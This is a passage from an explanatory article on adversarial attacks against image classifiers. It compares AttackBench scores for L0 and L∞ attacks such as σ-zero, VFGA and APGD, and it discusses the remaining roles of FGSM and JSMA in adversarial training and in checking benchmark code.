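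### The strongest attacks and the role of FGSM and JSMA

AttackBench appeared in 2024. These were the scores of some of its best L0 and L∞ attacks:

| Distance | Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero | 98.4% | 99.8% |
| L0 | VFGA | 80.2% | 71.2% |
| L0 | PGD-L0 | 66.7% | 39.2% |
| L∞ | APGD with targets | 97.6% | 99.2% |
| L∞ | APGD | 97.5% | 97% |
| L∞ | Iterative gradient sign | 94.6% | 98% |

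APGD with targets aims at several wrong labels in turn and keeps the best result. The L∞ scores are close together, so an attacker loses little by using iterative gradient sign instead. The choice of attack matters much more under L0. On CIFAR-10, VFGA needed 18 backward passes on average, compared with 999 for σ-zero, but on ImageNet VFGA failed on more than a third of the images.

σ-zero and the L0 attack that came second on CIFAR-10, FMN with 85.3%, are both the work of groups that include members of the AttackBench team. That doesn't make the scores wrong, and the team has published the code so that others can check them. But researchers tend to know their own attacks best, and the other L0 attacks ran with default settings that may have suited them less well.

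Nearly all of the best attacks rescale the gradient so that its size doesn't determine the step length, as FGSM does by keeping only the signs. Unlike FGSM, the best attacks take hundreds of steps, and none of the first-place attacks uses a fixed step size. Shortening the steps during the search lets an attack cover distance early and make fine adjustments later.

The 2024 ranking predates newer attacks such as Gradient-guided Random Search (2026), so σ-zero may no longer be the strongest L0 attack. APGD remains part of standard practice under L∞. AutoAttack, the suite Pan used in 2026 to measure the final robustness of networks trained with FGSM, includes two versions of APGD.

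That study also shows FGSM's main remaining use: generating training examples with little computation. JSMA has a smaller role. Its variants served as baselines for FastJSMA in 2025, but the 2026 experiments on Gradient-guided Random Search did not include JSMA.

FGSM is also useful for checking a benchmark's code. It is a single formula with one setting, and five libraries produce the same results with it. If a new implementation gives a different success rate on the same network and images, as DEEPSEC's did, its code probably contains a mistake.
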